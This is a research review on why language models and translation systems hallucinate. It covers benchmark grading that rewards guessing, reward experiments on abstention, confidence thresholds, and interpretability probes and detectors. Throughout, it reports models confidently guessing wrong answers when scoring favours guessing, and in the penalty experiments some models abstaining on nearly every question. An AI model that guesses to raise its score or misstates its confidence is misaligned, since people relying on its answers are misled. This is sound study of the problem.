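The loops that GPT-2 wrote resemble the oscillatory output of translation systems. In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) propose that repetition and confabulation are both *fallback behaviours*, which a model produces when it lacks the knowledge to continue. They place *degenerate text*, which rephrases earlier text or follows a repetitive pattern, between the two. On their account, weak models repeat themselves and stronger ones fabricate. If that also held for translation systems, it would connect oscillation, one of their typical failures, to confabulation, the typical failure of chat models.

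Their main test used 95 questions with short lists of answers. They usually asked for 25 items even when fewer existed. "The following 25 colors are in the Olympic rings", for example, has five correct answers, so the model must fill 20 places with something else or stop. They counted an item as correct or hallucinated at its first mention and as a repetition after that.

In Pythia, a family of eight models of different sizes with the same training data, larger models gave more correct answers, fewer repetitions and more hallucinations. A single model shifted in the same way during training, mostly repeating itself early on and fabricating more later. Instruction tuning usually had the same effect, although the largest Llama 3 model often stopped early or changed the subject. When asked about invented people, Pythia models with under a billion parameters fabricated about 15% of list items,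 and larger ones fabricated more than 30%. Within a single list, models typically gave correct items first, then false ones, then repetitions.

That last pattern is partly built into the scoring, because an item has to appear once before it can be repeated. Ivgi and colleagues compared the order with a random shuffle and found a highly significant difference, but a shuffle can put a repetition before the original, which is impossible in a real list. (Their printed formula also appears to have its inequality reversed, since it gives higher scores to the opposite order.) The finding that correct items precede false ones is more informative, though once a model has listed all five colours, no correct items remain.

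The request for 25 items also contributes to the trade-off between repetition and fabrication. If a model repeats itself less and has run out of correct answers, it has to fill the rest of the list with false ones. Ivgi and colleagues addressed this by removing the number from the request. Repetitions then fell from 16.4 per list in the smallest Pythia model to 9.7 in the largest, while hallucinations rose from 2.9 to 6.2. Biographies of obscure people showed a similar shift, so the list format alone does not explain the pattern.

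Their temperature experiment bears directly on exposure bias. Sampling at a higher temperature reduced repetition but produced more hallucinations and fewer correct answers. In the experiment by Arora and colleagues, the same change reduced both repetition and accumulated error. If accumulated error caused both repetition and hallucination, hallucinations should have fallen too. The comparison isn't clean, because random sampling introduces errors of its own. Greedy search always picks a correct answer that has a probability of 51%, but plain sampling misses it almost half the time. Still, the result suggests that reducing repetition may not reduce hallucinations, and may even increase them.

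Ivgi and colleagues' ordering transfers poorly to translation. Raunak and colleagues trained systems of the same size on noisy data, and some produced mostly detached output while others produced mostly oscillatory output, depending on how the false sentence pairs were arranged. Model strength cannot explain that difference. Koehn and Knowles's weakest English–Spanish system, trained on very little data, produced a fluent but unrelated phrase rather than the loop that the ordering would predict. Uncertainty about what to write next may well lie behind all these outputs, but it is too general to predict which one a system will produce. Ivgi and colleagues tested only recall of facts and left faithfulness to a supplied text for future work.

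## Experiments and audits on rewards for guessing

Missing knowledge alone doesn't explain why a model gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining. Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers test and train models. They proved that under right/wrong grading a guess never scores below "I don't know", and they argue that chat models have learned to guess as a result. For this to explain confabulation, popular tests must grade this way, and changing the reward must change how often models make things up.

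### What popular tests reward

Kalai and colleagues examined ten prominent benchmarks. Nine grade each response as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. These include GPQA and MMLU-Pro, multiple-choice tests of academic knowledge; Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a collection of very hard questions; and SWE-bench, in which a model writes a software patch that either passes the tests or fails. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade answers on a scale from 1 to 10. An "I don't know" can earn some credit there, but the grading instructions suggest it may score lower than a "fair" answer containing false statements.

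Guessing may raise scores even more on some of the nine benchmarks. HLE and two mathematics benchmarks use a language model to judge whether an answer matches the correct one, and this model occasionally accepts a wrong answer.

The audit covers how tests are scored, which is only indirect evidence about training. OpenAI concedes in its summary of the paper that evaluations do not themselves cause hallucinations. They matter because developers want their models to do well on them. However, reinforcement learning often uses the same grading rule directly. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) describes the standard method for questions with checkable answers, which gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, with no special credit for abstaining.

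### Confidence before and after post-training

Kalai and colleagues cite two OpenAI charts as evidence that GPT-4 lost calibration during reinforcement learning. The charts compare the probability the model gave to each option in a multiple-choice question with how often that option was right. A model that had learned to guess boldly would lose calibration in this way. But the questions had no "I don't know" option, and even a perfectly calibrated model can guess every time, so the charts do not measure willingness to abstain.

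In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) studied four open models whose developers publish every training stage. Moon compared them before and after preference optimization, which trains a model to favour preferred answers over rejected ones. Overconfidence on multiple-choice questions rose in all four, by 9.3 percentage points on average, while accuracy barely changed. Once Moon rescaled each model's probabilities with a single number, the two stages were about equally well calibrated. The training had exaggerated the models' confidence without destroying the information about which answers were likely to be right. Preference optimization doesn't require grading answers as right or wrong, so such grading is probably not the only cause of overconfidence in models.

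### Two models with similar accuracy

SimpleQA is an OpenAI test of short factual questions that counts correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately. Kalai and colleagues use it to compare two OpenAI models in the company's summary of their paper. The older o4-mini answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%.

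A leaderboard that ranks by accuracy would put o4-mini first by two points. Subtracting a point for each wrong answer would give o4-mini a score of −51 per hundred questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini −4. gpt-5-thinking-mini, the newer model, was right on 46% of the questions it attempted, compared with 24% for o4-mini, so it did not abstain at random. It still guessed too much for that penalty, since a model that always abstains would score 0.

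This comparison is an illustration, not an experiment, because the two models may differ in much besides their rewards. Earlier results in OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* also complicate it, since the reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview left more questions unattempted than gpt-4o-mini and gpt-4o. OpenAI suggests that reasoning may help a model detect when it lacks an answer. Yet o4-mini, which also reasons before it answers, hardly ever abstained.

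### Changing the reward

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained the same models on the same factual questions with two different rewards. The right/wrong reward gave +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, including "I don't know". The three-way reward gave +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a false answer. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over four sets of questions. In the last three rows, the model also received documents from a search.

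| Condition | Correct | False | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No documents, before this training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| No documents, right/wrong reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| No documents, three-way reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| Documents, before this training | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Documents, right/wrong reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Documents, three-way reward | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

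On closed-book questions, the right/wrong reward eliminated abstention and raised false answers by 10 points. This is the most direct evidence that such a reward can cause confabulation. The three-way reward cut false answers by more than half, but it also lowered correct answers by about one point compared with the untrained model and by nearly six compared with the right/wrong reward. A second model, Qwen 2.5 7B, showed the same pattern. Its closed-book false answers rose from 61.4% to 70.6% with the right/wrong reward and fell to 12.9% with the three-way reward. Its correct answers rose from 22.7% to 28.6% with the right/wrong reward and fell to 18.6% with the three-way reward.

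The effect follows from how the training works. The model answers each question several times, and training compares each attempt with the group:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely. Suppose a model attempts a question eight times, with one lucky correct answer, five wrong answers and two abstentions. Under the right/wrong reward, the average is −0.75. Before the division, the correct answer is 1.75 above average and the other seven are each 0.25 below it. These differences sum to +0.5 for the six answers and −0.5 for the two abstentions, so training favours answering, even though five of the six answers were wrong. Under the three-way reward, the average is −0.5 and the differences sum to −1 for the answers and +1 for the abstentions, so training favours abstaining.

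Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining. If a is that reward and q is the chance of being right, answering has an expected reward of q − (1 − q), or 2q − 1, so it pays only when

q > (1 + a)/2

The next table applies this formula to their results for Llama on one set of questions, with documents.

| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Correct | False | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
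| −1 | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

False answers fall steadily as the threshold rises, and the first reductions lose few correct answers. Raising the threshold from 0 to 50% halved false answers and lowered correct ones by less than 4 points, whereas raising it from 50% to 75% lowered correct answers by 6 points and false ones by less than 4.

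Mohamadi and colleagues found the same trade-off when they varied the penalty for errors instead. They trained Qwen3.5-4B on difficult mathematics problems. Without a penalty, it answered 11.4% wrong. A penalty of 1 reduced this to 6.25% and lowered the share of correct answers by only about 1 percentage point. A penalty of 10 reduced errors to 2.75%, but the model then abstained on 34% of the problems, and its correct answers fell from about 89% to 63%. Mathematical mistakes differ from invented facts, so this result is less relevant to confabulation than the previous one.

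Too large a penalty can make a model abstain on everything. In an experiment with logic puzzles, also by Mohamadi and colleagues, a small model trained with a penalty of 10 at one point abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles. That rate later fell to about 10%, but the model still abstained on nearly all the hard puzzles. With a penalty of 20, it ended up abstaining on every puzzle. *KARL* (2026) explains how this can happen even with the ordinary three-way reward. Early in training, many groups of attempts contain only wrong answers and abstentions, and in those groups abstaining always earns the higher reward. Once every attempt is an abstention, all the rewards are equal, so every advantage is zero and learning stops.

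Less drastic results are also common. After training with the reward in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), Qwen3-8B abstained on 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a factual test, and on 27.5% of those in GPQA. Its accuracy fell by less than 15% in relative terms, because it mostly abstained on questions it would have answered incorrectly. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that moderate rewards for abstaining cut wrong answers without severely reducing performance, particularly in larger models.

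The tested models with published sizes have at most about 8 billion parameters, so the exact trade-offs may well differ for commercial chat models. No reward eliminated confabulation. After the three-way training, Llama still gave false answers to a fifth of the closed-book questions.

### When the model is told the penalty

Models mostly keep guessing even when the instructions announce a heavy penalty for wrong answers. A model that guessed because it had calculated that guessing raises its expected score should stop. Mohamadi and colleagues gave 11 leading models questions in school mathematics, medicine and science, with stated penalties of 1 to 100 points for a wrong answer. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of the questions and got more than 10% wrong. Their behaviour hardly changed even at 100 points, where answering raises the expected score only above 99% confidence.

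Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found similarly flat abstention rates, even after they explicitly told models to use their confidence in deciding whether to answer. They then made the decision for the models, keeping an answer only when the model's stated confidence exceeded the threshold implied by the penalty. On HLE, with penalties of 10 or more, this improved the scores of all ten models. GPT-5-mini, for example, went from −0.54 to −0.09 on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty.

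Wang and colleagues conclude that the models have useful information about their own uncertainty but fail to act on it. That seems right but incomplete. All ten scores stayed below zero, the score a model would get by never answering. The models were also badly overconfident, with average stated confidence on HLE ranging from 51% to 94% although they got most of the questions wrong. A better decision rule could therefore fix only part of the problem.

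Some models respond to a stated confidence threshold, though imperfectly. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), both a model's confidence and the stated threshold affected whether it abstained. When the model was 80% confident, it was equally likely to answer or abstain at a threshold of about 67%, whereas a model following the rule would switch at 80%. Moon also summarizes a 2026 case study by Kalai and colleagues in which four leading models abstained more as the stated threshold rose. At thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four still scored below a model that always abstains.

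Moon's own tests, on 12 versions of small open models, show that models can abstain often without following the threshold rule. With a stated threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. When Moon added a line telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain", this rose to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have increased abstention, but it reduced it by less than one point. The added line had made the models cautious regardless of the penalty. One model abstained on 483 of 500 questions at the 50% threshold, although it got 32% of them right when forced to answer.

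Training on stated thresholds has had limited success. Moon trained one model to answer or abstain at thresholds of 50% and 90%, then tested it at others. It answered 31% of the questions at the 50% threshold but only 17% at the 30% threshold, where it should have answered more. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" raised the share it answered at the 75% threshold from 1% to more than 93%. A version trained on four thresholds answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, but its decisions still did not match the intended rule well. Mohamadi and colleagues likewise found that a single model trained with varying penalties responded only weakly to the penalty in its instructions, while separate models, each trained for one penalty, did better.

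These failures are compatible with the view that rewards teach models to guess. Mohamadi and colleagues read them as support for it, since a habit built up over thousands of training steps may persist despite a sentence of instructions. But the failures count against the idea that a model weighs the expected score of each answer. They also weaken the case for a remedy proposed by Kalai and colleagues, who want tests to state a confidence threshold in their instructions. This will do little for a model that cannot apply the threshold, though such tests could still help if developers trained models to do well on them.

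### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis (2025), an independent testing company, launched the AA-Omniscience benchmark in November 2025. Its main index subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones and counts abstentions as zero, so guessing raises a model's expected score only when its confidence is above 50%. Claude 4.1 Opus led at launch with a score only slightly above zero. In Artificial Analysis's April 2026 results, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 33, and in its September results, GPT-6 Astra led with 44.

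In late 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest index, 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46, according to Artificial Analysis. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, and its index implies that it answers about 22% of the questions wrongly and declines or only partly answers about 10%. Gemini 4 Carbon is not among the three most accurate models, the lowest of which scores 66%, so it answers at most about 12% wrongly and declines or only partly answers at least about 22%.

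These questions are hard, so the figures are weak evidence about everyday use. Still, when Fable 5.1 fails to give the right answer, it gives a wrong one about two-thirds of the time. Claude leads in accuracy but Gemini leads on the index, so the choice of score can still change which model comes first.

Artificial Analysis separately publishes a hallucination rate. Of the questions a model did not get right, this is the share it answered wrongly instead of abstaining. In September the lowest rate, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. A model with almost no knowledge can achieve such a rate by readily abstaining.

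Developers' own figures are harder to interpret. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reported that OpenAI first listed a hallucination rate of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra in its launch post, then changed it to 2% later that day. In the same revision, OpenAI lowered the figure for Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate of performance. Both sets of figures suggest a large improvement from Sol to Astra, but neither is comparable with AA-Omniscience results, because a hallucination rate depends on the questions and on what counts as a hallucination.

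Benchmarks have only partly adopted the proposed scoring. AA-Omniscience penalizes wrong answers, but it is a new test made for this purpose. Kalai and colleagues had wanted established benchmarks such as SWE-bench to change, arguing that new tests would have little effect while the main ones still rewarded guesses. Wang and colleagues applied penalties to HLE and GPQA, but for their own research. There is little sign that the benchmarks in the 2025 audit have changed their main scores.

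### The same incentive in translation

A translation system of 2018 could not abstain, and BLEU, the usual score, would not have rewarded it for doing so. BLEU measures overlap with a human translation and penalizes output that is too short. If a system produces 100 translations of 20 words each, as long as the human versions, and one of them is blank, the length penalty lowers the total score by about 1%. If that one is instead 20 words of unrelated text, the share of matching words and phrases falls by about 1%, which lowers the score by practically the same amount. A few chance matches on words such as "the" then give the unrelated text a slightly higher score than the blank.

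So the scoring in translation had the same flaw as the scoring of chat models. But translation systems did not usually abstain, so the scoring had no such behavior to suppress. The system that produced the leaflet sentence was also trained only by teacher forcing, without any reward for whole outputs. Wang and Sennrich's minimum risk training added such a reward, based on similarity to a human translation, and it made hallucinations less common.

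One reason similarity rewards can help is that they give partial credit, so the system can learn from the difference between a bad attempt and a worse one. A right/wrong reward gives every wrong birthday the same score, so a model that doesn't know the date can learn only from the occasional lucky guess.

The other reason is that a translator has the source in front of it. Rewards can train it to use that source more, but they can't make a model recall a birthday it never saw. Wei and colleagues applied the same right/wrong reward with and without documents. Without documents, Llama's abstentions fell by 14.8 points but its correct answers rose by only 4.6, so false answers rose by about 10 points. With documents, abstentions fell by 8.1 points and correct answers rose by 14.5, so false answers fell by 6.4 points. Qwen's false answers rose in both cases, by 3.6 points with documents and 9.2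 without. A reward that gives no credit for abstaining therefore does less harm, and sometimes helps, when the input may contain the answer.

The opposite effects of the two rewards are weak evidence against a shared cause, because the experiments differed in other ways. Only one of the rewards gave partial credit, only one of the systems could abstain, and only one had a source text. If Wang and Sennrich's system had been able to abstain, a similarity reward might have trained it to stop abstaining.

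Under the three-way reward, Llama's closed-book false answers dropped by 32.6 points while its abstentions rose by 33.7 and its correct answers hardly changed. The model had learned to withhold answers, but it still lacked the right ones. The translation system could not abstain, so it had to improve by writing different translations, though some of these escaped the error count only because they were less fluent. The incentive to guess is therefore a separate cause of false answers in chat models, in addition to whatever leaves them without the right answer.

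## What measurements inside the models show

The word probabilities Wang and Sennrich measured suggested that their medical translation system was relying on the words it had already generated instead of the German source, but output probabilities do not show what a prediction depends on. To find out, some researchers have traced predictions back through translation networks to the source text. Others have searched the internal states of language models for signs that a model lacks the answer to a closed-book question.

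### How much the source contributes

Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, used a method called *layer-wise relevance propagation*. It starts from the score of the word that the network ranks highest and works backwards. It divides this score among the units of the last layer, then divides each unit's portion among the units that feed into it, and continues down to the input words. The portion that goes from unit j to unit i in the layer below is

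v(i, j) · R(j), where the fractions v(i, j) for each j add up to 1

Under the *conservation principle*, every unit passes on exactly as much relevance as it received, so the total is the same in every layer. Voita and colleagues counted only inputs that raise a unit's value. If three inputs add 3, 1 and −2, the first gets three-quarters of the unit's relevance, the second a quarter and the third nothing.

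In a translation system, all the relevance ends up either on words of the source or on words of the translation written so far. With the total set to 1, the two shares at position t satisfy

R_t(source) + R_t(target) = 1

Suppose the medical system has written "Do not" and is choosing its third word. If "Do" receives 0.15 and "not" receives 0.45, the German words share the remaining 0.40, which is the source contribution. No words precede the first one, so its source contribution is always 1.

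Voita and colleagues trained English–French Transformers on 1 million to 30 million sentence pairs and averaged their measurements over 1,000 test pairs. The source sentence's contribution fell as a translation proceeded and dropped steeply at the end marker. Some decline is therefore normal, and only an unusually low contribution is suspicious. In systems trained on more data, the source contributed more, and its contribution was concentrated in fewer words.

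Voita and colleagues then replaced the words written so far with the opening of an unrelated sentence. The source contribution dropped sharply at every position, even when the unrelated opening was a single word. The drop was smallest in a system that had undergone minimum risk training. Another system, trained with a random tenth of the preceding target words replaced, also kept a higher source contribution than the ordinary system. The second result supports the exposure-bias account more directly, because random replacement mainly makes the preceding words less reliable, while minimum risk training changes other things too. However, they did not count hallucinations in these systems.

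A second attribution method, ALTI+, treats each layer's output as a sum of transformed input words and measures how much each word adds to the sum. *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (2022) applied it to hallucinations triggered by placing an unknown-word symbol in the translation. The source text contributed little to these hallucinations. In both studies, though, researchers put the misleading words in the translation, so a system that hallucinates unprompted might behave differently.

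### Hallucinations that a system writes by itself

Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*, altered only the source. They misspelled or capitalized words in English sentences, or inserted a word at the start, and collected 2,200 cases in which a good Chinese translation turned into an unrelated one. The source contribution, measured by relevance propagation, was about 0.1 higher during these hallucinations than during the good translations.

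The better sign was how the contribution moved across the source. A system that translates properly draws on different source words as it writes different parts of the output. During a hallucination, the distribution of contributions over the source words stayed almost the same from one output word to the next, with most of the weight on a few words near the start of the sentence. Xu and colleagues measured this with the cosine similarity between contributions in neighbouring stretches of the output, which is 1 when two distributions have the same shape. A system can therefore assign the source a large share of the contribution and still get little guidance from it about what to write next.

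A detector built from these patterns, with fewer than 400 parameters, reached an AUC of 91% for German–English and 97% for English–Chinese on unaltered sentences. The AUC is the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen hallucination as more suspicious than a randomly chosen other output, so chance is 50%. Without the measure of how static the contributions were, the detector reached only 77% and 80%.

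Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022), in *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, tested for hallucinations under more ordinary conditions. Their German–English system translated 1.3 million clean sentences similar to its training data. They used several detectors to select 3,415 suspicious translations, which professional translators then judged. Even among these, 60% were correct and only 294 were hallucinations: 118 fully detached from the source, 90 strongly but not fully detached, and 86 oscillatory.

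A popular sign failed this test. Earlier researchers had associated hallucination with attention concentrated on the marker at the end of the source, but almost all translations flagged for this were correct. The best detector that needs no human translation was the average log-probability per word:

(1/L) · Σ log P(word k | source, earlier words)

L is the number of words in the output. A low value means that the system found its own translation improbable.

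*Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation* (Dale, Voita and colleagues, 2023) added the source contribution, measured by ALTI+, to the comparison. The last column gives the share of flagged translations that were fully detached when the threshold was set to catch 90% of fully detached translations.

| Detector | AUC, all hallucinations | AUC, fully detached | Correct flags, fully detached |
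|---|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability | 83.0% | 93.5% | 31.0% |
| Source contribution (ALTI+) | 84.9% | 98.7% | 67.4% |
| COMET-QE, a model that rates translation quality | 70.2% | 66.1% | 6.0% |
| LaBSE, a model that compares meaning across languages | 91.7% | 98.5% | 70.3% |

A low source contribution is an excellent sign of fully detached output. When partial detachment and oscillation also count as hallucinations, it is no better than the probability the model assigns to its translation. LaBSE, which doesn't use the translation system's internals, does best overall. The annotated set could not include hallucinations that none of the original detectors flagged.

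Xu and colleagues found a higher share, which is hard to reconcile with this result. The two groups used different attribution methods and language pairs, and one group induced hallucinations while the other studied those that occurred naturally. Xu and colleagues also compared each hallucination with a good translation of nearly the same sentence, whereas Dale and colleagues compared across sentences. No one has varied these factors one at a time. Until someone does, "the decoder ignores the source" fairly describes many fully detached outputs but not every hallucination.

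The probability a model assigns to its translation is also an unreliable sign of hallucination. On Xu and colleagues' German–English test of European Union legislation, its AUC was 38%, worse than chance. Faithful translations with rare words got low probabilities, and some hallucinations consisting of common words got high ones.

Guerreiro and colleagues also tried to repair 200 flagged translations. They had the system translate each sentence ten more times with random parts of the network switched off, then used COMET-QE to choose the best attempt. The share of correct translations rose from 33% to 85%, and the number of hallucinations fell by two-thirds. So the system could already translate most of the sentences correctly. Fully detached outputs were the hardest to repair. Only 4 of 44 different detached outputs were exact copies of training sentences, but the outputs did contain long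 passages that were frequent in the training data.

### A weak start in the encoder

All these measurements concern what the decoder draws on, but the encoder may already have lost the meaning. Yan, Meng and Zhou (2022), in *Probing Causes of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translations*, tested this with *probes*, small classifiers trained to read information from a network's internal states while the network stays fixed. They trained the probes to predict the words of the human translation from each encoder layer. The translation system had been trained on English–German news and general text, and the test used 7,883 sentences from TED talks. The system had apparently hallucinated when translating 652 of them.

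At the embeddings, the vectors that represent single words before any layer has processed them, the probe got 39.0% of words right on the whole test but 28.6% on the hallucinated part. After the sixth and last layer, it got 43.4% and 31.5%. Most of the gap was therefore already present in the embeddings, which points to poorly learned words as much as to a faulty decoder.

Yan and colleagues removed one component of the decoder at a time. Removing the fifth layer's attention to earlier output words left the accuracy gap between all sentences and hallucinated ones at about 12 points. Removing attention to the source reduced the gap to 2 points, and they conclude that attention to the source is the vulnerable component. But this also lowered accuracy on the whole test from 59% to 23%, which left much less room for a gap.

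The way Yan and colleagues selected hallucinations is a bigger problem. They counted a translation as hallucinated if it shared almost no words with the human one, and their probes also had to predict the human translator's words. A sentence that the human had translated very freely would be counted as hallucinated and score badly on the probes, even if the system had not hallucinated. The 10-point gap probably overstates the encoder's weakness, though it fits the finding that systems do badly on words that were rare in their training data.

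### Names that a model recognizes

A closed-book question has no source text to track, so researchers have looked for signs that the model recognizes the question's subject. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong.

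They then examined the model's internal state at the last piece of each name with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites the state as a weighted sum of many directions, with only a few weights above zero at a time. Across all four categories, some directions were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones. One of the directions for unknown names was active on "Michael Joordan" but not "Michael Jordan", and on the invented song title "Turquoise Submarine" but not the Beatles' "Yellow Submarine".

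To test whether these directions do anything, Ferrando and colleagues changed them while the model was running:

new state = old state + α · d

Here d is the direction and α sets the strength. Adding the "unknown" direction made the smaller chat model refuse almost all of 100 questions about unknown names, and could also make it refuse a question about a famous player. Deleting that direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals. Adding the "known" direction made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player it had otherwise declined to answer about. Random directions served as a control. The effects were weaker in a larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

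Ferrando and colleagues found the directions in the base model, before any training to refuse. Post-training apparently linked refusal to a representation of familiarity that had formed during pretraining. This offers a mechanism for the results of the experiments on rewards. A model can learn to abstain because it already represents, to some extent, whether a name is familiar.

The directions also affect how information moves through the network. Certain parts of the network attend strongly to a known name and carry facts about it to the position where the answer begins. They attend less to unknown names, and adding the "unknown" direction reduced attention even to known ones. An unknown name therefore contributes less to the answer, much as the source sentence contributes less to a fully detached translation.

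A model can recognize a name without knowing the fact in question. Ferrando and colleagues found another direction whose activation just before the answer tended to differ between right and wrong answers. In ordinary text, this direction activates on phrases such as "under investigation" in a sentence about the cause of a fire. Its AUC for detecting wrong answers was 73%, well above chance but too low to rely on.

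### Probes for truth and answers that vary

Other researchers train probes directly on answers labelled right or wrong. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) cites 2023 work by Azaria and Mitchell in which such probes predicted whether a statement was true better than the probability the model assigned to it. Preiß tested 130 probe variants for a master's thesis, *Hallucination Detection with the Internal Layers of LLMs* (2025). The best reached an F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, of 0.82 out of 1 on one benchmark, but the probes did not generalize to other benchmarks. A probe may therefore learn something about a particular set of questions rather than about truth.

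*Semantic entropy* relies on repeated answers instead. The method samples several answers to one question, groups those with the same meaning, and computes

entropy = −Σ p(c) · ln p(c)

where p(c) is the share of answers in group c. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) contrasts this with entropy over the next token, which measures uncertainty about wording. "3 July" and "July 3rd" begin differently but belong to one group. DeepSeek-V3's three different birthdays for Adam Kalai form three groups with a third of the answers each, so the entropy is ln 3, or about 1.10. Three identical answers would give 0.

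According to *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Farquhar and colleagues showed in 2024 that high semantic entropy detects confabulations in the narrower sense, where the answers vary, and that the method works on unseen questions. Chakrabarti adapts it to single claims in long answers by checking whether each of 25 other answers supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither. If all 25 repeat the same false claim, the entropy is 0 and the claim looks reliable.

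Sampling many answers takes a lot of computation, so Kossen and colleagues introduced *semantic entropy probes*, which estimate the same uncertainty from a model's internal states. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for hallucination detectors, uses a version trained on answers labelled correct or hallucinated. Despite its name, this version is a truth probe, and it may share the weaknesses of other truth probes.

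Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, suggest when such detectors fail. They had two open models complete 12,293 factual sentences. Llama 3 8B might complete "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with "Portland" because it has learned nothing about her, and the same sentence about Barack Obama with "Chicago" because the two names often occur together. Both answers are wrong, but only the second draws on something the model has learned about the person.

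To separate the two kinds of error, Cheang and colleagues blocked the flow of information from the name to the end of the prompt and measured how much the output probabilities changed. They called an error *associated* with the name if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and *unassociated* otherwise. Llama made 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones. The cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, because many correct answers must also fall below that average, and the name may still have influenced errors classed as unassociated.

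| Detector (Llama 3 8B) | AUC, unassociated errors | AUC, associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last internal state | 93% | 69% |
| Probe on attention to the name | 92% | 58% |
| Probability of the answer | 86% | 49% |
| How often people look up the name on Wikipedia | 87% | 48% |

Nearly every method that worked on unassociated errors failed on associated ones. Cheang and colleagues report that methods based on consistency between answers also struggled. They conclude that internal states mostly reflect whether the model is recalling something, not whether the result is true. But the probes still picked up a little information about associated errors.

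Training the model to refuse ran into the same difficulty. After training on 1,000 unassociated errors, Llama refused 82% of new questions that led to such errors but only 28% of those that led to associated errors. It also refused 29.5% of questions it had previously answered correctly. When trained on associated errors instead, it refused only 33% of new questions that led to them.

Familiarity changes the kind of error. For the least-viewed names, 94% of Llama's answers were unassociated errors and 1% were associated errors. For the most-viewed names, the figures were 34% and 14%. More data about a subject therefore makes correct answers more likely but also enables confident errors that are harder to detect.

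### When the source is in the prompt

Language models that translate allow a closer comparison because the source text is in their prompt, often alongside instructions and example translations. In *Analyzing Context Contributions in LLM-based Machine Translation*, Zaranis, Guerreiro and Martins (2024) applied the method behind ALTI+ to Llama 2 and to Tower, a version of Llama 2 further trained on translation. Each prompt contained five example translations before the sentence to translate.

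In one case, Tower copied the translation from the first example in its prompt instead of translating the sentence it was given. That sentence contributed about a quarter as much to the output as the example's source text did, and its share shrank as the copying went on. Across the test sets, low source contribution detected fully detached output from Tower with an AUC of 97% for German–English and 89% for English–Russian. For Llama 2 translating English into Russian, the AUC was 52%, close to chance.

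The difference probably comes from what the models wrote. Tower's hallucinations were mostly copies of examples in the prompt, so they visibly came from something other than the source sentence, while Llama 2's usually were not copies. Another language model labelled the hallucinations, which adds some uncertainty, but hardly enough to explain a gap this large. The same sign of hallucination can therefore work for one model and fail for a closely related one on the same task.

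Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Paying More Attention to Source Context*, describe a failure that combines features of translators and chat models. They asked Llama 2's chat version to translate a Chinese sentence meaning that "we" just want "you" to say sorry sincerely. It answered, "Sorry, I'm just an AI and I cannot lie to you." Attribution showed that the model relied heavily on its own first word, "Sorry", through almost the whole output. A correct translation would include that word, but chat models also begin refusals with it, and the model continued with a refusal. This is the same error as "Chinese hamster", with phrases from post-training in place of medical ones.

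One remedy compares the model's predictions with and without the source. *Contrastive decoding* picks the next word y with the highest value of

log P(y | source, earlier words) − α · log P(y | earlier words)

The second term penalizes words that would be likely regardless of the source. Suppose that after "Chinese" a system gives "hamster" a probability of 0.5 and "production" 0.3, but would give them 0.6 and 0.01 without the source. With α at 0.5 and natural logarithms, "hamster" scores −0.44 and "production" scores 1.10, so the system writes "production".

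Zhang and colleagues tested contrastive decoding on sentences that Llama 2 was prone to translate unfaithfully, and BLEU rose by an average of 1.2 points. Three people also judged new translations of 100 sentences, 64 of which had originally produced hallucinations. Contrastive decoding and the paper's other methods each cut that number by a factor of at least 2.5. The sentences were chosen because their original translations were bad, so any change of method would probably have brought some improvement. On ordinary test sets, contrastive decoding raised or lowered BLEU by at most 0.2 points, which suggests that it helps mainly where the model had made too little use of the source.

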